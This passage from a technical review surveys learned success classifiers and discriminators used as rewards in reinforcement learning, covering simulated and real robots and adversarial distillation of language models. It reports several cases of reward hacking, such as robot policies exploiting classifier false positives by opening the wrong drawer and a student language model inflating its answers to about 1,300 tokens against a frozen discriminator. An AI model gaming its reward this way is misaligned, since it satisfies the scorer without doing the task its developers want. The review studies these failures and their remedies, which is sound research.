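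VICE also beat the true reward on Ant and Pusher, and on Pusher it worked about as well as the hand-written distance reward. The true reward is zero until the robot first reaches the goal region, so it gives no guidance on the way there. VICE's reward varies along the way, in states that resemble none of the success examples. Here, unlike in many of the earlier examples, the values that the network filled in outside the support were useful.

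The frozen classifier differs from VICE in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show why it failed. Besides never being retrained, it has far fewer negatives, all from a random policy. For Ant it has 500, while VICE collects 10,000 new samples on each of 1,000 passes. VICE also uses the structured discriminator. A frozen classifier trained on the ten million samples from a finished VICE run would help show whether the gain comes mostly from better negatives or from retraining itself, but the study doesn't include this control.

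### Classifying future success

Eysenbach and colleagues ran a larger comparison to test their method, *recursive classification of examples* (RCE), which has no separate reward. Its classifier C(s,a) estimates whether the robot will solve the task at some later step, giving less weight to more distant steps. The odds C/(1 − C) are the estimated probability of future success.

Success examples get label 1. For an ordinary move from one state to the next, let w be the classifier's current odds at the next state and γ the discount factor. The move then gets the soft label

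γw / (1 + γw).

The label is 0.20 when γ = 0.99 and w = 0.25, and it approaches zero as w does. Each round of training therefore passes some of the value of a success back to the states that led to it. A corridor that leads to the goal can get a high value even though every sample of it comes from the policy.

The experiment used seven manipulation tasks, each with 200 success states. In five, a simulated Sawyer arm opens a drawer, pushes a puck, lifts an object, puts a lid on a box or moves an object from one bin to another. The other two are opening a door and hammering a nail into a board. The baselines included VICE, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), frozen versions of some reward learners, and SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 for success examples and 0 for everything else.

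RCE did best on all seven tasks. On bin picking and hammering, no baseline made progress. SQIL was the strongest baseline, but it progressed only on the two easiest tasks. Every baseline solved a very simple reaching task, so a basic programming error in the baselines is unlikely.

Other differences between the methods could explain part of RCE's advantage over the baselines, so that advantage alone doesn't show that learned rewards fail off the support and that RCE avoids the problem. The VICE baseline was built on the DAC code and its classifier received only the state, so it probably wasn't the structured discriminator of the original. RCE also combined predictions from one step ahead and ten steps ahead, which substantially improved its results on pushing and drawer opening. The SQIL baseline didn't do this. For bin picking, RCE needed a further change. It normally uses the lower of two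 classifiers' predictions, but those were too small on this task, so it used the higher one instead. The paper plots task scores but not the baselines' learned rewards, so its results don't show whether the baseline policies exploited those rewards.

On some tasks, RCE did about as well with few success examples as with larger sets. It needed only 100 for reaching, 20 for pushing and one for opening the drawer. A single open-drawer state contains almost no information about the density p+, so the classifier must have generalised from it. The recorded moves then showed which states led to an open drawer.

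### Successes that match no example

One image task tests generalisation more directly. The arm has to reach an object whose radius and height change every episode. The robot can't change the object's size, so it can't reproduce any of the success images exactly. RCE learned the task, and the baselines made some progress but more slowly. A classifier that had memorised its success images would have treated every new success as a failure, so at least RCE's classifier had generalised beyond them.

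The task is still easier than a true off-support test. The success images seem to come from the same range of object sizes as the training episodes, so a new object usually falls between sizes the classifier has seen. This is a gap in the finite sample, in a region where p+ is positive. An object twice as large as any in the examples would be a harder test.

In another image task, the arm has to clear an object off the table. The experimenters made the success images by deleting the object from the scene and placing the gripper at random. Only RCE made progress. Every method, including RCE, failed on image versions of the seven harder tasks. The experimenters suspect the obstacle is learning long-term values from images, which would be a separate problem from the meaning of the reward.

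Eysenbach and colleagues also admit that the classifier's predictions "are not well calibrated". The odds represent a probability, so they can't exceed 1, and C should never be above 0.5. When they constrained the output to that range, performance didn't noticeably change. A policy can do well with wrong probabilities as long as the classifier ranks the available actions correctly in each state. Using the same output to decide whether the robot had finished would require better calibration.

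### False negatives and misleading cues

When the policy's own successes enter the negative pool, their reward falls. Eysenbach and colleagues show a version of this in a two-dimensional navigation task with two groups of success states, one closer to the start. With a fixed set of evenly spread moves, the agent went straight to the closer group. When they periodically added data from the current policy, the closer successes appeared more often among the negatives and their predicted value fell. The final policy visited both groups. This is the right behaviour under the worst-case theory, but a user who only wants the task done would prefer the shorter route.

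*Positive-unlabelled learning* tries to correct for false negatives. It treats the policy's samples as an unlabelled mixture in which a share η are successes with density p+. The failures then have weight π − η·p+ at each input, and the classifier maximises

η·E₊[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)] − η·E₊[log(1 − D)].

Where π is larger than η·p+, the best output is D = η·p+/π. Suppose the policy's true success share is s and no failures look like successes. Then π = s·p+ at a success, so D = η/s. If the designer could always set η equal to s, D would be 1, and a finished task would keep its high reward however often the policy succeeded.

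But s is unknown and changes during training. Eysenbach and colleagues ran two methods of this kind, ORIL and PURL, with loss functions from Zolna and colleagues and from Xu and Denil. Both used η = 0.5 throughout. The table shows the exact logit for a success under the loss above.

| True success share s | Ordinary discriminator | Positive-unlabelled, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | no upper limit |
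| 50% | 0.7 | no upper limit |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

With η fixed at 0.5, the assumed share of successes is too high while fewer than half of the policy's samples succeed, and the weight π − η·p+ is negative at the successes. A flexible network can then improve its objective indefinitely by raising the logit on every success example, similar to the train-loss hacking that Kato and Teshima describe. PURL's version limits this by stopping the corrected term from falling below a set margin. Once the policy nearly always succeeds, the reward for a success falls to zero anyway, so the fixed η protects successes mainly in the middle of training.

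Neither method made progress on bin picking or hammering. This is weak evidence against the correction, because a policy that never drives in the nail produces no false negatives to correct. A task that the policy solves about half the time would be a better test.

Misleading cues are a related problem, since a classifier can separate the two classes by anything that differs between them. The gripper touches the puck in the success examples for pushing and the handle in those for the drawer. A classifier could tell these examples from a random policy's states by the gripper alone, and if it were then frozen, it would reward a robot for touching the puck without moving it. Retraining removes the cue once the policy has learned to touch the puck. Placing the gripper randomly, as in the table-clearing images, is a simple way to weaken the cue in advance.

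Adding reliable failures to RCE's training as extra negatives, an apparent remedy for both problems, left results about the same for hammering and made them worse for the door. The added failures were starting states, in which the task is never solved. These states are easy to recognise as failures, so they probably taught the classifier little.

### When the episode can end early

Many simulated walking tasks end the episode when the robot falls. Any strictly positive reward then favours staying upright, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out, so a good score on such a task is weak evidence that the reward is accurate.

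The program could compute the total reward after an episode ends directly, as γ/(1 − γ) times DAC's learned reward for the finished state, but Kostrikov and colleagues found this much less stable. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies any error in that reward by 99.

DAC also aims to use less simulation. GAIL could learn most standard walking tasks from about 200 expert steps, but it needed up to 25 million simulated steps. DAC reduces that number by a factor of about ten on average, partly by drawing its negatives from a buffer of all past policy samples. In theory, DAC should reweight the buffer to match the current policy, but it leaves the weights out because estimating them is difficult and could make the discriminator's updates very noisy. It still works well without them, so the bias from old negatives is tolerable on these tasks. DAC also needs a penalty on the discriminator's gradient,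 since a discriminator trained on a buffer overfits easily.

Chirra and colleagues show the effect of early endings more clearly. They tested several reward functions on five control tasks, in which every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and on small versions of arcade games, in which an episode could end early. They used ten expert demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth step. The scores below are averages over 16 runs, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, and r is the density ratio. The second column gives the scores for a reward they found by automated search.

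| Task | Discovered reward | √r − 1 | 2(1 − 1/r) | +½ if r > 1, −½ if r < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (game) | 0.66 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Breakout (game) | 1.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.49 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| Reacher | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Walker2d | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

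The three functions on the right are negative whenever the policy visits a state more often than the expert does. In the games, policies trained with any of the three score no better than a random policy, but on tasks with a fixed episode length, √r − 1 nearly matches or beats the discovered reward. The plain logit also did poorly in the games, though slightly better than −log(1 − D) on the control tasks. Chirra and colleagues think its mostly negative rewards led policies to end their episodes early. The reward in the last column never exceeds ½ in size but still fails in both games and on HalfCheetah, so limiting a reward's size by clipping does not guarantee that it will work.

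### Searching for a better reward function

To find the discovered reward, Chirra and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new functions by combining pairs of earlier ones. They tried 200 candidates in about three hours, all on a small version of Space Invaders. For each candidate, they trained policies and measured how far the resulting behaviour was from the expert's. The best function was

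½ · D · (tanh ℓ + 1),

where ℓ is the logit. Since ½(tanh ℓ + 1) is the logistic function of 2ℓ, this is D multiplied by a steeper version of itself.

| Logit | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 5.01 | 20 |
| D | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Discovered reward | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On Space Invaders, the discovered reward improved the normalised score by 12.5% over −log(1 − D), the best of the existing functions. It also did better on average on tasks not used in the search. It scored lower than the plain logit on Reacher and had a slightly lower median across the control tasks.

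The upper limit of 1 can't be the only explanation. When the experimenters compared D alone, ½(tanh ℓ + 1) alone and the product of the two on Space Invaders, the product did best and D did worst, although all three stay between 0 and 1. They also measured the logits of the state–action pairs that policies visited during training. Many were between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2 that they associate with random behaviour. The discovered reward is almost 0 in that tail, while D and −log(1 − D) are still above 0.1. D is a workable bounded reward, but a steeper function seems to be better.

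Many of the measured logits were between −2 and 0, so clipping them at ±5 would probably have changed very little. The runs therefore hardly tested whether a bound protects against false maxima outside the support of the success examples. One of the five best functions from a second search gives a reward of 0.88 at a logit of 2 but only 0.0006 at a logit of 4, so a policy would gain almost nothing from a very high logit. However, a success the policy has only just discovered can also have a very high logit, and this function would give it almost no reward.

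Bounding the reward didn't always help. Eysenbach and colleagues derived the reward implied by RCE's classifier and tried to keep it between 0 and 1, but saw no benefit. Constraints on the discriminator can matter more than the choice of reward function. The next table gives Chirra and colleagues' average scores over three games.

| Constraint on the discriminator | Discovered reward | −log(1 − D) |
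|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Slope penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The discovered reward performs best in three of the five rows. For −log(1 − D), changing the constraint moves the score from 0.32 to 0.85, a larger difference than switching reward functions makes in any row.

### A reward without a discriminator

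All the rewards described so far depend on the policy's density, so they change whenever a discriminator is retrained. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) fits a reward to the expert's data alone and fixes it before the policy starts training. The tasks are humanoid motions such as walking, running and kicking, and the examples are pairs of successive poses from motion capture.

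They add Gaussian noise to the expert's samples and train a network whose slope points from each noisy sample back to the original. If the fit is exact, the network's output is the log-density of the noisy examples, up to a constant. Suppose the nearest example is at distance d and the others are too far away to matter. With noise of standard deviation σ, the reward is then

−d²/(2σ²) + a constant.

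At d = 10 this is −0.125 for σ = 20 and −50 for σ = 1. Wide noise gives a gentle slope over a large region, while narrow noise separates good imitation from nearly good imitation. NEAR learns 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. Training starts with the widest level, moves to a narrower one when the average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back if the return drops by the same percentage.

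Outside the support of the success examples, the reward now reflects distance from them. Since the policy's density no longer appears in the reward, the reward can't rise without limit there as it did for the bell curves. But the reward measures how typical a motion is, so an unusual way of completing a task still earns little. Training also requires noisy samples wherever the policy might go, because beyond the widest noise the network extrapolates like any other.

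Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with *adversarial motion priors* (AMP), a discriminator-based method for the same kind of task. They first ran three tests on AMP's discriminator. In one, they stopped updating a walking policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples but kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the fixed policy varied widely, though less when the policy had been trained for longer. Some of this variation would occur even with a perfect training procedure, because logits on separable data keep growing during training.

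The NEAR paper also measures the discriminator's output on expert samples moved away from their original positions. The output fell with distance on average, as it should, but its standard deviation was large compared with its mean. A policy could therefore find high rewards far from the data even though the average reward there is low. A discriminator retrained against fixed policies reached perfect accuracy within 75 iterations, as Arjovsky and Bottou had found for images. The paper doesn't report the distance test for NEAR's own reward. The evidence that this reward is smooth is pictures from a two-dimensional maze and a proof that covers the region reached by the noise.

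Given these results, we might expect NEAR to win easily. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the body pose error, in metres, over five training runs.

| Motion | Expert clips | NEAR | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 74 | 0.51 ± 0.15 | 0.51 ± 0.07 |
| Running | 26 | 0.62 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.01 |
| Left punch | 19 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.32 ± 0.01 |
| Crane pose | 3 | 0.94 ± 0.15 | 0.82 ± 0.09 |
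| Mummy walk | 1 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.41 ± 0.01 |
| Spin kick | 1 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |

AMP had lower error than NEAR on four of the six motions, and its advantage was clearest where there was only one clip. Diwan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of capturing a whole distribution from so little data, whereas a classifier only has to separate two classes. NEAR's results also varied more between runs on five of the six motions, although the method is meant to make training more stable. On the mummy walk, NEAR's average speed was 0.33 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.40, compared with the expert's 0.73, so in some runs the humanoid may hardly have moved.

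NEAR matched the expert's smoothness of movement more closely than AMP did on four of the six motions. When the experimenters added a reward for reaching a target, NEAR also had a higher combined task return than AMP, with 2.75 against 2.23 for walking and 1.74 against −0.15 for running.

Diwan and colleagues say it is still unclear why adversarial methods perform comparably despite the faults in their discriminators. Part of the reason may be that the policy was rarely far from the data in this experiment. Every episode started from a pose in the expert's recordings, and the simulator reset the humanoid when it fell. The evaluation also used only the 20 trajectories with the highest reward, so the scores wouldn't reflect failures in the others.

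The return often dropped when the noise level changed, especially at the later, narrower levels, where some of the policy's motions suddenly fell outside the region that the noise covered. For walking and running, a single fixed level of about 9.2 worked as well as the full schedule, but on the crane pose, the schedule reduced the average error from 1.38 to 0.94. Even a reward that does not depend on the policy can therefore change during training, and each switch can put the policy back outside the region where the reward is well defined.

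## Evidence from robots

In Singh's pushing case, the classifier outputs a success probability of 1.0 while the object is still off the marker. The arm is in an odd pose that the negative examples didn't include. Those examples may have included many images of the object off the marker, but only with the arm in more ordinary positions, so the training loss didn't determine the classifier's output for the odd pose.

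The policy could find this gap without exploring widely. Reinforcement learning tries small variations of each action and repeats those that raise the reward. With log D as the reward, an arm movement that happens to raise D from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the reward from −4.6 to −3.0, and the next update makes similar movements more likely. Once D reaches 1, log D is at its maximum of 0, so pushing the object onto the marker can't increase the reward. Singh shows a single recording, which establishes that exploitation happens but not how often.

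An obvious fix is to collect better negatives in advance. *PAKT* does this for tasks such as fitting a memory module into its slot. A person steers the robot through short episodes and holds down a button while the task counts as done, which produces about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images per task. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a half-inserted part or contact with the wrong slot, to reduce false positives. But these are failures that a person can foresee, and few people would think to photograph the odd pose from the pushing task.

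### Asking a person about the highest scores

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) collected labels from a person during training. At fixed intervals, the program shows the person the state with the highest classifier output since the last query. The person marks it as a success or a failure, and the classifier trains further with the new label.

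Singh and colleagues found that asking about the states where the classifier is least certain, with D near 0.5, didn't work well, although this is the more usual choice. Suppose the robot has visited one failure with D = 0.5 and another with D = 0.99. Their rewards under log D are −0.69 and −0.01, so training pushes the policy toward the second failure. Only high-scoring states can be false positives, and training pushes the policy toward them, so a label there corrects the most damaging error. The disadvantage of asking about high-scoring states is that the robot will rarely ask about a genuine success with a low score.

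Singh and colleagues also combined the queries with VICE. VICE already treats every visited state as a negative, so the program uses only the "success" answers, adding those states to the success examples. The labels therefore mainly counteract the opposite error, in which VICE treats the policy's own successes as negatives, with label 0.

The real-robot experiments used a seven-joint arm whose policy received only an 84-by-84-pixel colour image. Each task started with 80 success images. The last four columns give success rates over ten trials.

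| Task | Queries | Training time | Frozen classifier | Queries only | VICE only | VICE with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book into a free slot | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. The difference between the frozen classifier and the combined method is large on every task, but ten trials of a trained policy don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. In simulation, with five random seeds per method, queries alone and VICE alone both varied widely from run to run. With ten success images, VICE alone solved simulated pushing on every seed, but with 80 it failed completely on the real task.

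As in the simulated comparisons, the success rates don't show whether the policy exploited the frozen classifier or got no useful signal from it.

The classifiers in these experiments could also train on blended images, a technique called *mixup*. A blend of 70% success image and 30% policy image gets a label of 0.7, which encourages the output to change gradually between the two classes. In simulation, mixup greatly improved door opening and ball lifting but slightly hurt pushing. A classifier's outputs between its examples can therefore matter as much as its errors far from them.

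### A progress score with a discriminator

Yang and colleagues' method, *Rank2Reward*, combines a progress score with a discriminator logit. A policy could exploit the progress score in states outside the expert videos. The progress network is trained on pairs of frames from the same expert video to give the later frame a higher score u. With u set to 0 at the start of the video, the estimated probability that a state s is further along than the start is p(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−u(s))).

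The method maximises the average of log p minus α times the KL divergence from the policy's states to the expert's. This divergence is minus the average exact logit, so the reward becomes

r(s) = log p(s) + α · ( log D(s) − log(1 − D(s)) ).

At the start of the video, p is 1/2 and log p is −0.69. Since log p cannot exceed 0, even a completely spurious progress score can raise a state's reward by at most 0.69 relative to the starting state. With α = 1, a state whose logit is more than 0.69 below the starting state's therefore earns less than the starting state, whatever its progress score. The logit has no such limit, so this protection depends on the discriminator scoring the state correctly.

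Yang and colleagues plotted the scores from the progress network and the discriminator in a two-dimensional maze with 20 demonstrations. The progress network gave high scores to regions that no demonstration had visited. The discriminator at first gave higher scores to most of the right half of the maze, and it separated the demonstrated routes from the rest only as the policy trained.

*Rank2Reward* learned six tasks on a real five-joint arm with image input, taking under two hours for each of the harder ones. The experiments compared it with GAIL, which lacks the progress score. Both methods finished close to the goal on the two simplest tasks. In reaching, *Rank2Reward* ended 0.31 centimetres away and GAIL 0.43; in pushing, the distances were 0 and 1.26 centimetres. In a sweeping task, *Rank2Reward* cleared the table, while GAIL left 60% of the objects on it. *Rank2Reward* also learned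 drawing, drawer opening and pushing past an obstacle, all of which GAIL failed to learn.

These results show that a progress score helps a discriminator, but not that the discriminator prevents exploitation of the progress score. Testing whether it does would require training a real robot on the progress score alone, and Yang and colleagues ran that version only in simulation. They also warn that their discriminator is sensitive to background changes, which is a practical problem outside a laboratory.

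### Choosing among a policy's own proposals

More recent methods often start from a pretrained policy that already succeeds some of the time. Tsao and colleagues use this to compare successful episodes with failed ones, so each new success joins the positive class instead of the negative one. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, any policy that maximises their combined reward also maximises the original reward for finishing. This holds because an action that once led to success from some state can do so again. The proof relies on visit counts and a fixed penalty for unvisited states, which a neural discriminator doesn't guarantee.

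*DIVER* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) uses the same kind of log-ratio but doesn't train the policy against it. At each decision, a frozen policy proposes N short action sequences. A small network scores each one by its logit for belonging to a successful episode rather than a failed one, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. Since all the proposals start from the same state, an error that raises their scores equally doesn't change the choice.

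This procedure limits how far the robot can move off support in a single decision. Suppose the policy proposes a strange action once in 1,000 samples and the scoring network always gives it the top score. With N = 16, the robot executes that action in about 1.6% of decisions, whereas a policy trained without constraint to maximize the score could learn to do it every time. But over 50 such decisions, the robot takes the strange action at least once in about 55% of episodes, compared with 5% if it always executes the first proposal.

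Park and colleagues also weight the training data. At each recorded state they sample 32 proposals and measure how much the policy's internal representations of them differ. States where the representations differ more get more weight, because the choice of action probably matters more in those states, for example just before a grasp. With these weights the output is no longer an exact log-ratio, and Park and colleagues use it only as a ranking score.

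The real-robot test used a Franka arm on four tasks, with 24 episodes per task and N = 16. The scoring network was trained on 94 successful and 66 failed episodes. The frozen policy alone succeeded in 58.3% of the 96 test episodes. Adding an unweighted scoring network raised this to 65.6%, and adding the weighted one raised it to 71.9%. The weighted network's gain of 13 successes over the frozen policy is about twice its standard error. Its gain of six over the unweighted network is smaller than its standard error, so the evidence for the weighting comes mainly from simulation.

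In a simulated set of long tasks, the success rate of the older of two policies rose from 83.5% without selection to 84.0%, 86.3%, 87.5% and 89.3% as N increased from 4 to 32. Increasing N therefore didn't expose serious errors in this range. But staying close to familiar actions wasn't enough by itself. In a simulated kitchen, a score that only favoured familiar state–action pairs raised the newer policy's success rate from 43.1% to 43.9%, while DIVER raised it to 54.7%.

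Selection also can't supply an action the policy never proposes. On the kitchen's single navigation task, the older policy never succeeded with any of the selection methods. With the newer policy, selection by DIVER raised success from 0% to 15%.

### Reweighting recorded actions

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting*, use a log-ratio before the robot moves, to set how much each recording counts when their policy learns to imitate recorded actions. A scoring network receives the situation and the recorded action, and must identify the camera observation that followed from a pool of outcomes that mostly belong to other recordings. If it gives the true outcome a probability of 0.5 in a pool of 100, the score is log(0.5 × 100), or 3.9. With an ideal scorer and a large pool, the score approaches the log of how many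 times likelier the outcome is after that action than in the pool overall.

Each recording's weight is exp(score/β), clipped to between 0.25 and 4. No recording can count more than 16 times as much as another, so the KL divergence between the reweighted data and the original is at most log 16, or 2.77 nats. This bound applies only to the training data, and the trained policy may still reach new states. But the policy is not trained to maximise the score, so training does not reward it for finding states that the scorer overrates.

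Late in training, average scores were between about 2.8 and 3.8. With β at its starting value of 1.5, these scores give weights of 6.5 to 12.6 before clipping, so even an average recording's weight is clipped to the upper limit of 4. Because the loss divides by the sum of the weights, the method mostly reduces the influence of recordings with unclear outcomes.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks across three real robots, with 20 trials per task.

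| Training data | Equal weights | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policy for each robot | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| One policy for all robots and two simulators | 50.0% | 63.8% |

With pooled data, reweighting improved results on all 12 tasks, and the gain is about three standard errors if the trials are independent. The gain for separate policies is only about 1.4 standard errors. In the simulated kitchen, success was 55.6% with clipped weights, 54.3% with equal weights and 49.1% without clipping. Unclipped log-ratios did worse than equal weights even though the policy had no way to exploit them.

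The score measures how recognisable an action's consequences are, not whether the action succeeds, so a robot that reliably knocks over a cup can score highly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves the data and doesn't directly optimise task success.

### The right action on the wrong object

Several robotics groups now use large vision-language models as frozen reward models. These models score a video against a written instruction and aren't trained only on one task's success examples, but a policy can exploit their false positives as it can a discriminator's. *Robometer* (2026) compares a new model, also called Robometer, with an earlier one called RoboReward. Each served as both the reward and the success detector for improving a pretrained policy on a real robot arm. The policy started at 20% success and reached 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward, each over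 20 trials.

RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. The two models also differ in their training data and in how finely they score progress, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 30-point difference comes from these false positives.

Later the same year, in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in Robometer itself. They trained policies in simulation against several rewards, then ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per row. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. In a wrong-object failure, it opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task.

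| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on corrected Robometer | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Only the reward differed between the trained policies, so this comparison is much better evidence about cause than the earlier ones. The 24.2% comes from a scene with a tempting wrong drawer, so it isn't a general rate of exploitation. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the difference from true completion runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

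Robometer scored successes above wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, but neither the success rate nor an overall accuracy test on the simulated episodes would have revealed this weakness. The success rate improved, and Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Overall accuracy was high because wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures, and Robometer scored successes above the other failures about 91% of the time.

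The policy already opened the upper drawer before training, whereas it had not produced the odd arm pose in the pushing case. Restricting the policy to familiar behaviour therefore gives little protection. In one set of experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the policy and trained only a selector, which for the drawer task chose among 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. Wrong-object failures still increased in 11 of 20 training runs across the drawer task and a block-stacking task.

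They attribute the increase to the exponential reweighting that a KL penalty produces. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. In the drawer task, the starting policy's wrong-object failures had an average reward of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for successes and well above the overall average of 0.32. Most of the policy's episodes were low-scoring failures, and training turned some of them into successes and others into wrong-object failures.

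This gives a check that needs only the starting policy's episodes. Luo and colleagues applied it to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and its predictions were correct for all nine. They made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of the stacking task, the check predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase, and they rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, it predicted no increase, and wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

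For the corrected reward, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position after an episode and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. Rendering again without moving the objects back didn't help, so the correction depends on the repositioning.

The correction can't be used when training directly on a real robot, because nobody can re-render the scene with the drawer closed. The check can still be done if a person labels videos of the starting policy. Luo and colleagues used between 120 and 512 episodes for the check, compared with 5,040 for one training run.

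## Experiments with language models and other generators

In most language-model studies, the success examples are a strong *teacher* model's answers to a set of prompts, and the policy is a smaller *student* model. Companies often sell access to their best models through interfaces that return only text, so the student can't learn from the teacher's token probabilities. The usual approach is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token. A discriminator adds a score for answers that the student writes itself.

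### Scoring answers in pairs

Ye and colleagues call their method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer, which gives one score r for a whole answer. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the teacher and one from the student, with the *Bradley–Terry* loss

log(1 + e^(−(r_teacher − r_student))).

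The discriminator's loss falls as its score for the teacher's answer rises above its score for the student's. The student trains to raise the scores of its answers, while the discriminator keeps retraining on the student's new answers.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, from Meta, proves that the best score is again a log density ratio. Fix a prompt and take two possible answers, i and j, whose scores differ by d = r_i − r_j. The teacher writes i and the student writes j with probability p+(i)·π(j), and the reverse happens with probability p+(j)·π(i). These two answers therefore add

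p+(i)·π(j)·log(1 + e^(−d)) + p+(j)·π(i)·log(1 + e^d)

to the expected loss. The derivative is zero when e^d = p+(i)·π(j) / (p+(j)·π(i)), which gives

d = log( p+(i)/π(i) ) − log( p+(j)/π(j) ).

Setting every score to log(p+/π) plus a constant satisfies this condition for all pairs. The constant can differ between prompts without affecting training. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and GAD's optimiser, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the group's average score from each score, which removes the constant, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more likely.

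The proof assumes a finite set of possible answers, each with positive probability under both models. Language models meet this condition more easily than cameras do, because they give every token some probability, unless the provider cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling. But an answer with positive probability may still never appear in the data. The log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so an average of 0.07 nats per token comes to 23 nats over a typical 329-token answer, which is more than the 20 nats at which Rhodes and colleagues expect a density chasm.

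The derivation also shows that when the assumption fails, because the teacher would never write either i or j, both products are zero. The two answers still score below the teacher's, but the loss doesn't determine which of them scores higher. GRPO depends on this comparison because it only compares the student's answers with each other.

### A frozen discriminator and longer answers

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and collected its answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. Each student trained by imitation for one pass through the data, while the discriminator trained alongside it, and then adversarially for two more passes. For each test prompt, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer and marked both it and the student's answer out of 10. The score is the student's percentage of the combined marks, so 50 means the two received equal marks. If the reference gets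 8 marks, a score of 51 means the student got about 8.3.

| Student | Before training | Imitation only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The teacher scored 51.7. On prompts from three other sources, imitation sometimes lowered the score, while GAD raised it for every student. In nearly all comparisons, human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time.

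For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues trained a student by imitation for one pass, held it fixed, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student began to produce answers of up to 1,300 tokens, nearly four times the teacher's average. GAD showed no such change over its run of about 2,400 steps, roughly 1,600 of them adversarial.

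Here, unlike in the simulated Ant task, the policy was clearly exploiting its reward. The published lengths suggest that this might start with a small difference between student and teacher answers. After full imitation training, all five students wrote slightly shorter answers than the teacher (320 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model, against 329). A discriminator that associated greater length with the teacher would be roughly right near 329 tokens but badly wrong at 1,300. The same overshoot occurred with the bell curves.

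GAD's KL penalty is unlikely to prevent this, because its weight is only 0.001, and cancelling the overstatement in a frozen exact logit takes a weight of 1. The two weights aren't directly comparable, though, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

The two discriminators were trained differently even before one of them was frozen, which weakens the comparison. The frozen one was trained for two passes on a single fixed student, which may have left it more overfitted. Freezing GAD's own discriminator after the warm-up would have been a cleaner test. Retraining also didn't entirely remove the drift in length. On the chat prompts, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student's answers grew from 339 tokens before training to 438 after GAD.

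### Poor overlap at the start

Ye and colleagues also removed each half of the warm-up in turn. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

| Training | Chat prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without imitation first | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |

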